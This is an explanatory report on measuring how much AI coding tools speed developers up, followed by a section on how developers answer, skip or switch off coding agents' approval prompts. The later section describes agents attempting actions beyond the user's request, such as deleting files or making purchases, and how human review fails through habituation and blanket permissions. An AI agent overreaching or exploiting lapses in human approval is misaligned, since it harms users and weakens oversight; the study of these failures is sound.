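This could reconcile some of the answers to METR's survey. If people were thinking only of their AI-assisted tasks when they said "three times as fast", and those tasks made up 43% to 75% of their work, the overall speed-up would be 1.4 to 2 times, the same range as the median gains in value. METR instead thinks that people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick but aren't worth much.

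Suppose Mara, from the online shop, spends 36 hours of her week on ordinary work that would have taken 40 hours without AI. She uses AI in the other four hours to build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She has done 80 hours' worth of work in 40 and can truthfully say she is twice as fast. But she would never have spent a week on the dashboard, and it is only as useful to the shop as two hours of her ordinary work without AI. The value of her week has therefore risen by 5%, from 40 hours of that ordinary work to 42.

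The formula assumes that developers still need the same mix of programming and other work. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where extra code can partly replace other work, for instance when trying out three versions of a feature replaces a long discussion about which to build. In a standard economic model of this kind, if developers produce three times as much code and still spend half their time on other work, total output rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, instead of 1.5.

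Kwa applies the model to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they spend half their time programming, each researcher's output would be √8, or about 2.8, times as high, which exceeds the formula's limit of 2. He thinks the true figure is probably around 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate depends heavily on whether the extra code is as useful as the old. A rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial suggests that AI-written code takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, in which case eight times the code provides only about 4.4 times the functionality. Kwa also lists tools that colleagues at METR have built with AI and would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a map of a project's tasks.

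### Asking for better estimates

A company that wants to know how much time AI saves can get better answers by asking developers about particular pieces of work. "How long did this change take, from your first prompt until it was merged, and how long would it have taken without AI?" is easier to answer than a question about productivity in general. The time should include prompting, waiting, checking and repairs, because developers may forget these parts. Developers should be able to report a loss of time as easily as a gain, although the NAV IT survey shows that this alone won't make people report losses.

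Developers should also say which tasks they would have skipped without AI. Those tasks should be counted separately, because even one, such as building a dashboard, can double a developer's apparent speed. METR's questions about months and copies are a reasonable start for estimating the value of the work. Asking a developer two versions of a question shows whether the answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

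METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who it thinks might give more grounded answers about value. This is worth trying, but there is reason for caution. The experts who forecast the result of the 2025 trial hadn't watched the developers at work, as a manager can, but they knew a great deal about the trial, and their estimates were still less accurate than those of the developers taking part.

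Even with these changes, developers can't compare their work with the same work done without AI. A company can partly provide that comparison by running a small version of METR's trial on its own tasks.

Where nobody has made such a comparison, the size of the claimed speedup matters. Developers in METR's trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. If a developer who claims to be three times as fast has overestimated by the same factor, they are still twice as fast. If they claim to be 1.4 times as fast, the same error would mean they are slightly slower. The error could be larger or smaller with other people and newer tools, so this calculation can show whether a claim would survive an error of that size, but it can't give the developer's true speed. A company shouldn't plan around a self-reported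 saving of 20%, because METR's developers reported that saving when AI was slowing them down.

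## Measuring speed when developers decline to work without AI

A trial like METR's needs developers who will do about half their tasks without AI. METR found enough in early 2025. When it began a second experiment that August, more developers refused to take part, and many who agreed left some of their tasks out of the experiment.

### METR's second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that again randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI for each task. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited another 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. These 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding one project's code. By then, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become much more common among open-source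 developers.

The change in completion time was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a 6% speed-up for all the developers together.

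The estimate for the returning developers is 37 percentage points lower than the first trial's +19%. This is only weak evidence that the tools improved dramatically, because six of the original developers are missing from the estimate and ten people are too few to measure the change precisely. Surprisingly, the new developers gained less, even though some of them worked on small, young projects, which should be easier for AI. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that this difference may just be chance.

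### Why METR distrusts its own result

METR says the data give an unreliable signal of how much AI speeds developers up, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI.

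Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. Across all the tasks, it saves 60 × 5 + 40 × 60 = 2,700 minutes out of 10,000, or 27%. If developers withhold half of the 40 tasks from the trial, it covers 80 tasks, on which AI saves 60 × 5 + 20 × 60 = 1,500 minutes out of 8,000, or about 19%. If they withheld all 40, the measured saving would be only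 5%.

Recruiting more developers who behave the same way wouldn't help. It would only give a more precise estimate of the 19%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This is likely but not certain, because developers can only withhold tasks on which they *expect* AI to help, and those in the first trial expected a speed-up but were slowed down. This time, TFD found that developers were 12% faster with AI on tasks where they had forecast that it would save them at least an hour, compared with 5% on the other tasks. This suggests that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but the evidence is weak because TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the difference larger. TFD also estimated a speed-up of roughly 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much.

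METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed. Because expectations and pay both changed between the two trials, nobody can tell how many developers METR would have kept at the old rate.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. In the first trial, the unfinished tasks were split almost evenly between those that allowed AI and those that didn't. This time, the imbalance could have made AI look less useful than it was.

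Time per task is also hard to measure because some developers now run several agents at once or do something else while an agent works. Suppose Tom, from the online shop, gives an agent a task at 10:00 and merges the result at 11:00, but spends 45 minutes of that hour on a second task. If he records 60 minutes for the first task and 45 for the second, he has logged 105 minutes in an hour, and AI looks slower than it is. If he records only the 15 minutes he spent on the agent's task, he leaves out any time he lost by switching between the two.

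METR nonetheless believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI was helping more by early 2026, though it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change. METR seems right about the direction, given how much the tools had improved, but its first trial gave good reason to distrust what developers say about their own speed.

### Giving everyone the same task

Developers can't hold back tasks if the researchers choose them. The best-known experiment of this kind is GitHub's web-server exercise (Peng and colleagues), which used an early version of Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) points out that the participants were freelancers, about half of whom earned less than $10,000 a year.

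Paradis and colleagues wanted to test a task closer to a company's real work. In the summer of 2024, they gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to complete a service that logs messages from a made-up product. The engineers had to search Google's code, edit several kinds of file and get all the tests to pass. A randomly chosen half could use three AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code or wrote code from a description. The researchers measured time automatically in the editor and related tools. They estimated that AI made the engineers about 21% faster, but the confidence interval was wide.

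Giving everyone the same short task should lose fewer AI enthusiasts, because people will more readily give up AI for an afternoon than for half of their work over several months. It also makes times easy to compare. But the result depends on the task. Google's engineers didn't know the code they had to change, and METR's first trial suggests that AI helps more with unfamiliar work. A fixed task also can't show how AI changes a developer's ordinary week, which includes choosing what to work on.

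Even in a laboratory, participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) therefore gave both groups an AI tool in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and was told to give only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines, so the students still had to do most of the programming.

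The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Both groups then added features with only the chatbot, and those who had used the agent did not do much better, although they had started from better code. Timing only the first finished version therefore misses some of the drawbacks of using an agent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar loss of understanding in a randomised trial with 52 developers, except among those who used AI for explanations instead of delegating the work.

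Comparing an agent with a limited chatbot can't show how much time AI saves over no AI at all. That hardly matters to many companies, because they are choosing between ways of using AI. They could compare two of these by randomly assigning one to each of their developers' tasks, and few developers would refuse.

Stanford researchers have since run a larger fixed-task study. According to the registry entry for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, employees of a large Indian IT firm spent a day on two blocks of seven programming tasks each. The experiment ended in August 2026, so it should provide evidence about much newer tools than those Google tested.

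### Assigning AI to people instead of tasks

Researchers can also give some developers AI for all their work and others none. Those with AI then have time to learn the tool, change how they plan their day and run several agents at once. Developers also have no reason to withhold particular tasks from the study, because researchers don't randomly decide whether each task can be done with AI.

In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that those with access to an early version of Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. If the pull requests were the same size and the developers worked the same hours, each pull request took about 21% less time (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). The gain seems to vary a good deal by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper by Cui and colleagues, in which the gain was 13% to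 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture.

When Copilot was new, developers assigned to work without it did not have to give up a tool they were used to. Today, the same experiment would ask half of its participants to give up AI completely, so METR expects even more people to refuse. The experiment would also need many more participants, because one developer may merge ten pull requests a week and another only one, and in small groups this variation can hide the effect of AI.

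Recruiting people who haven't started using agents avoids the refusals. In March 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists, who write code to analyse data, and compared them with a control group over six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the social scientists given Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

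Six months is a short time to write a paper. The two groups' AI use was also fairly similar, with 42% of those with free access and 35% of the control group using it for analysis. An effect on the few people whose habits changed would be hard to see in the average. In the same research, social scientists who had already chosen to use agents produced more work than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with, so this doesn't contradict the trial's result.

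Anthropic's design doesn't require participants to give up tools they already use, but it excludes enthusiasts. It can measure how agents affect people who were slow to adopt them, but not how they affect the enthusiasts METR was missing.

### Counting output

Researchers can measure speed without asking anyone to work without AI by comparing how much developers produce before and after they adopt it. The largest study of this kind, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It combines their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, and distinguishes completion tools, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone on a whole task.

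So many developers now use AI privately that a comparison group from the same year would probably include hidden users. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. They estimated these increases for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
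| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times (+150%) |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times (+30%) |

The further a measure is from typing code, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

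(θ × *A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means the two aren't easily substituted and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, tripling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and even unlimited code could raise it by only 26%. The same kind of limit applies to a coding tool when programming is only half the job.

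In their checks, Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI had not already been speeding up compared with their matches, and that the method did not detect false effects from coding tools without AI. Still, a developer might start using an agent on the day a big project begins. The project would raise the number of commits whether or not the agent helped, and earlier activity wouldn't reveal this. The 180% figure is therefore better evidence that coding activity rose than of exactly how much AI raised it.

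Releases aren't a perfect measure of useful work either. If each release now contains more features, a 30% increase in releases understates the gain. But Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps without any increase in total use during the first three months after launch. People may need longer to discover good apps. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, like the online shop's sales report.

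*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of code, tasks and calendars to compare 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool increased coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and more changes needed revision. A trial that times only the person writing the code misses the extra time colleagues spend reviewing it.

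### Pull requests among people who chose the tool

Pull requests are the easiest output for a company to count. In 2026, Microsoft's researchers found that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests. That finding has much better support than Anthropic's claim, from the same year, that users of auto mode, a setting in which an automated check approves an agent's actions, "ship about 25% more PRs".

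*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates how much more engineers merged after they began using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent. It covers engineers who used either tool in the second week of January 2026. The researchers used 15 months of earlier data to measure how closely these engineers' output had followed that of colleagues who never used either tool, then used the colleagues' later output to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents. Over the four months after that week, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, the estimated change was −1%, so the method doesn't seem to produce false gains.

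This is fairly good evidence that the agents helped, but the engineers still chose to use them, and some may have done so because they had a busy few months ahead. They already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding another kind of AI tool. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

The same study found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Engineers both merge more pull requests and use agents more in weeks when they spend more time coding and less in meetings, so some difference would appear even if agents saved no time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

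Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the 25% figure for adopters on the company's Team and Enterprise plans, but does not identify the comparison group or state whether adopters had already merged more before they switched. Until August 2026, people had to turn auto mode on themselves, and busy developers had the most reason to, since it would spare them the most prompts. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the engineers who had been creating the most pull requests were the most likely to try a new agent and keep using it.

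Differences in which engineers choose to use auto mode can produce the whole 25%. Suppose a company has 40 busy engineers who each merge 6 pull requests a week and 60 others who each merge 3.5. Thirty of the busy engineers and 20 of the others turn on auto mode, which has no effect on how many they merge. The auto mode users merge an average of (30 × 6 + 20 × 3.5) ÷ 50 = 5 a week, and the remaining engineers average (10 × 6 + 40 × 3.5) ÷ 50 = 4. Auto mode users therefore merge 25% more.

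Auto mode may well save time, since developers no longer have to wait at each prompt. Anthropic could measure how much without asking anyone to give up AI, by making auto mode the default for a random half of its customers first and comparing the output of the two halves.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Without a comparison group, researchers can also ask a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent with the agent, and got time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

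METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases it checked, the model's time estimate was longer than a person's. The transcripts also leave out the work people did without Claude Code, so the gain across the whole job is probably smaller.

METR's measure of time spent with AI may also overstate the time saved. It counted only the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. If a developer sends a prompt, reads the agent's changes for half an hour and then replies, most of the reading doesn't count. The people who check their code most carefully could therefore appear to save more time than they do.

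The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR thinks this may explain some of the difference, and that trials where developers do one task at a time could underestimate what AI can do. However, the tasks people give to a second or third agent may be less valuable than those they give the first.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI, then added up the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. But the total was less than 12 hours on about three quarters of the days, and for the typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was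 2.5 times the lowest.

Both methods also count work done only because AI made it quick, such as Mara's dashboard, at the full time it would have taken by hand. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, found that a quarter of the descriptions of work done only because of the agent were of tasks that people would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. In METR's transcripts, the staff member who reviewed eight of their own pull requests said that about half of the work, measured by the hours it would have taken by hand, wouldn't have happened without AI.

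A note by METR (2026) uses an example to explain how this affects the measurement. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still divides the day equally, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

- The old day's work, four of each, used to take eight hours and now takes six, so the engineer is 1.33 times as fast.
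- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the engineer is 1.5 times as fast.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is 1.41.

Transcripts measure the second of these, which is one reason their figures are so high. A fixed task that resembles people's work before AI comes closer to measuring the first. The order holds only if people divide their time well and know how much AI speeds up each task. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that they do.

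### Results by date of the tools

| Tools | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early Copilot | Same task for everyone (Peng and colleagues) | 56% less time |
| Early Copilot | AI assigned to people (Cui and colleagues) | 26% more pull requests |
| Summer 2024 | Same task for everyone (Paradis and colleagues) | About 21% faster |
| February to June 2025 | AI assigned to tasks (METR's first trial) | +19% completion time |
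| From August 2025 | AI assigned to tasks (METR's second experiment) | −18% for returning developers, −4% for new ones |
| January 2026 | Transcripts (METR) | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks with an agent, as an upper bound |
| January to April 2026 | Output of adopters (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | 24% more merged pull requests |
| 2022 to 2026 | Output of adopters (Demirer and colleagues) | Up to 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
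| March to October 2026 | AI assigned to people (Anthropic) | 14% more projects started, no more papers |

The results don't form a trend, because the studies measured different things. Only METR's two experiments used nearly the same method, and together they suggest a speed-up that METR couldn't measure well in the second experiment.

None of the randomised results in the table come from professional developers using the tools of late 2026, which can do much longer tasks alone than the tools METR tested. Planning around the 19% slowdown would now be a mistake, because a speed-up in writing code is much more likely, and for some developers it may be very large. The best evidence still suggests a far smaller gain in finished software than in the amount of code written, and a company that has not added time for review is likely to see the same difference.

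## Approval prompts: who reads them and who switches them off

A coding agent saves the most time when it can keep working while the developer does something else, but an approval prompt stops it until the developer responds. This gives developers a reason to approve prompts without reading them or to turn them off in the settings. Most figures on how often developers do these things come from Anthropic, which can count the prompts in Claude Code and the responses to them.

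### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous, and four invented developers each answer all of them:

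| Developer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and rejects only the dangerous requests | 99.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Rejects the dangerous requests and 25 that would waste time | 97% | 5 of 5 |
| Rejects 30 that would waste time and approves the dangerous ones | 97% | 0 of 5 |

The perfect reviewer in the first row approves a higher percentage of requests than the average Claude Code user, and that rate is only half a percentage point away from the rate of someone who reads nothing. If two developers each approve 97% of requests, one can catch every dangerous request while the other catches none.

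The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer requests that users didn't want. Users who often said no may also have moved to other settings, leaving more agreeable users to answer the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say which commands the prompts were for in either period.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users reject with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that they reject. The rejected plans are good evidence that people read and refuse some of what an agent shows them. But a plan describes what the agent will build, and a developer can reject it just because they prefer a different design, while few people have a preference about a command that runs the tests. Even a developer who read everything would reject plans far more often than commands, so the contrast can't show how many of the other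 97% of permission requests were approved carelessly.

Researchers can measure a catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that people stop, only if they know which requests are dangerous. The simplest way to know is to plant a dangerous request themselves.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

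Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many participants, the margin of error from chance is only about two percentage points in either direction. It is much less certain that developers would behave the same way at work. The testers had no code of their own in the environment and nothing to lose if it broke. Approving a destructive command can be reasonable on a machine that someone will wipe afterwards. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 82.2% of the 107 software practitioners who answered their questions about permissions were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would have raised the catch rate.

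It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. They are described as professional testers in the article but as paid developers in Anthropic's chart of the result. Anthropic gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how easy they were to recognise.

Anthropic published the test when it announced its new default, and a low human catch rate was a strong argument for the change. Anthropic recorded the answers, so there is no particular reason to doubt the count. But it had an interest in the result, and it chose the setting, the commands and the people. An independent repeat on developers' own projects would be more useful than a larger version of the same test.

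But these limits would have to change the result a great deal to make it reassuring. Even if developers caught twice as many dangerous commands in their own code as the testers did, they would still approve nearly three out of four dangerous commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop. The late group might also include more people who were careless from the start, because someone who never reads prompts gets through them faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic could separate the two effects by placing the dangerous command at a random point and comparing only testers who went past 50 prompts, but it doesn't say whether it did this.

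### A study in which people refused more

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while approving 94.1% of the actions the task needed.

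Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, whereas a coding agent often shows a command. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had little chance to get into the habit of approving. The day ended after 18 prompts, long before the point where Anthropic's testers did worst. The actions were also milder. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind.

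Yan's 59.6% is good evidence that people can review an agent's actions at least to some extent, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands developers catch. How well they review actions seems to depend on the information in the prompt and how often they see a prompt that matters.

### How people stop noticing repeated prompts

Psychologists use the term habituation for people's weakening response to something they encounter repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it in *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), using brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments. By the end of three weeks, people followed permission warnings substantially less often. When the warnings kept changing in appearance, the decline was much slower, and people still followed them at a high rate after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School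 of Business at the researchers' own university, reports that slight changes in appearance led users to pay attention to warnings and follow them 20% more of the time.

Harmless messages can cause the same problem. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. This carryover happens without people noticing, so it can affect even someone who knows the difference between the two. Making warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the effect.

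These findings fit coding agents closely, because a request to run the tests and a request to empty a database can appear in the same box with the same buttons and differ only in their text. In Anthropic's test, too, only the text changed, so testers who had stopped reading had nothing else to alert them. But none of the habituation research was about developers or agents, so it can't show how fast the effect sets in for someone whose own project is at risk.

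Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows Vista, which asked for permission before any change that affected the whole system. In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, reports that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. Meanwhile, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. People didn't refuse a larger share of prompts when they saw fewer of them, but a high approval rate proves little here, as with Claude Code.

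Microsoft's laboratory test of understanding is more informative. Only 13% of participants could give specific details of why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. In tests of a new design for Windows 7, 83% could. These figures don't measure how many bad requests people would catch, since someone who knows why a prompt appeared may still approve a bad request. But people need to understand a request to make a good decision about it, and the increase suggests that the old prompts were much of the problem.

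Even an attentive developer can't judge some of a coding agent's approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The online shop's command to empty the test database would look just as routine if a settings file pointed it at the live database.

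### Who reads the prompts, by their own account

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others recruited through industry contacts, social media and programming forums. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and deciding on each request exhausting, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

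If half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully and recognised the danger, the catch rate would have been around 50%. The results don't contradict each other, because the testers and the practitioners were different people. But either the testers were much less careful, or people who say they read prompts carefully still miss many dangerous ones.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. About a third check which file the request names. This is a sensible way to use limited attention as long as requests look as dangerous as they are, but most of these habits wouldn't catch a request to run a set-up script that deletes files.

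In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at North Carolina State University, careful code reviewers were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%). If the true figure for the others is 67%, the figure for careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to about 74%, so they may be somewhat more careful with prompts as well.

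For each type of action, a minority of respondents often approved without close review, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for going online or using outside services.

Respondents who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow tired of more prompts.

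Other explanations are possible. Respondents may have known about a worrying practice because it was their own, or they may have learned of an incident after approving the command that caused it. People who are frank about one bad habit may also be frank about another. Each respondent answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first. The answers don't suggest that telling developers about accidents would help, though only an experiment could show that it doesn't.

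Two more results fit this pattern. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. Respondents who gave agents more freedom in planning, architecture or security work approved all seven types without close review more often. Wu and colleagues found no sign that the developers who delegate the most make up for it by reading the remaining requests more closely.

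The survey had no question about which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings. A developer who has allowed all routine commands sees prompts only for unusual ones, instead of for every command as under the default settings, so the same answer can describe very different behaviour.

### Switching the prompts off

A developer can avoid approval prompts by granting a standing permission, which stops the agent from asking about a certain type of action, or by turning on bypass mode, which stops it from asking about any action.

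A rough calculation helps to explain why people who take security seriously might decide that approval prompts aren't worth answering. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt came up every two minutes, a developer would see 600 a week and spend 80 minutes answering them. If 5 in every 1,000 requests were dangerous, three of those 600 would be, and a developer who caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests would usually stop none of them. The prompt frequency and the share of dangerous requests are invented, and the calculation leaves out the loss of concentration, which may well matter more than the 80 minutes.

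According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users who switch off all prompts accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them per session. The study found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports.

Standing permissions are more common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some rules are narrow and harmless, such as one that allows a program that formats code. Others allow every command, or every script in one programming language, which in practice is nearly as broad.

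Anthropic reports that 5% and 43% had these broad rules, but doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48% of all users had a broad rule under the first reading, and about 24% under the second. Either way, a large minority had in effect turned off the prompts for the commands that could do the most damage.

Developers can do this without intending to. Suppose Tom, from the online shop, has an agent that wants to run a short Python script to count the orders in March. Tom reads the script, sees that it only counts orders, and chooses the option to allow Python scripts from now on. The next day the agent writes and runs a Python script that deletes what it takes to be duplicate orders. Tom sees no prompt, because he has already allowed all Python scripts. In its March article, Anthropic says that many users set up such blanket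 rules for convenience.

Sixty-two percent of users had skipped approval prompts at least once, either by telling the agent not to ask again about commands or by using bypass mode. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is a better measure of everyday practice.

The 25% includes sessions with very different risks. Some developers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, where a mistake may require only a restart. Others run it on a laptop that stores their passwords and is connected to the live database. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. Some of those who gave blanket approval still kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off limits. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate these groups, so readers can't tell from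 it how many sessions had no protection.

An approval rate covers only actions that trigger a prompt. Anthropic's 97% approval rate therefore leaves out actions that ran under a standing permission or in bypass mode. As more users write broad rules, the rate covers a smaller share of what agents do.

Some people want to decide every time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission. In Yan's experiment, a second group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action.

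The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the second group later and because that group saw only the requests they had chosen to see. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Still, wanting to be asked for approval is a poor predictor of how often someone will refuse a request.

The settings have changed since Anthropic collected most of these figures. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started with an automated check instead of the prompts, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that extended this to every plan. Prompts come back if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A developer who sees a prompt then faces a much riskier set of requests than before and has seen few other prompts that day, so neither the 97% nor the 13.6% applies.

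### Less oversight, or a different kind

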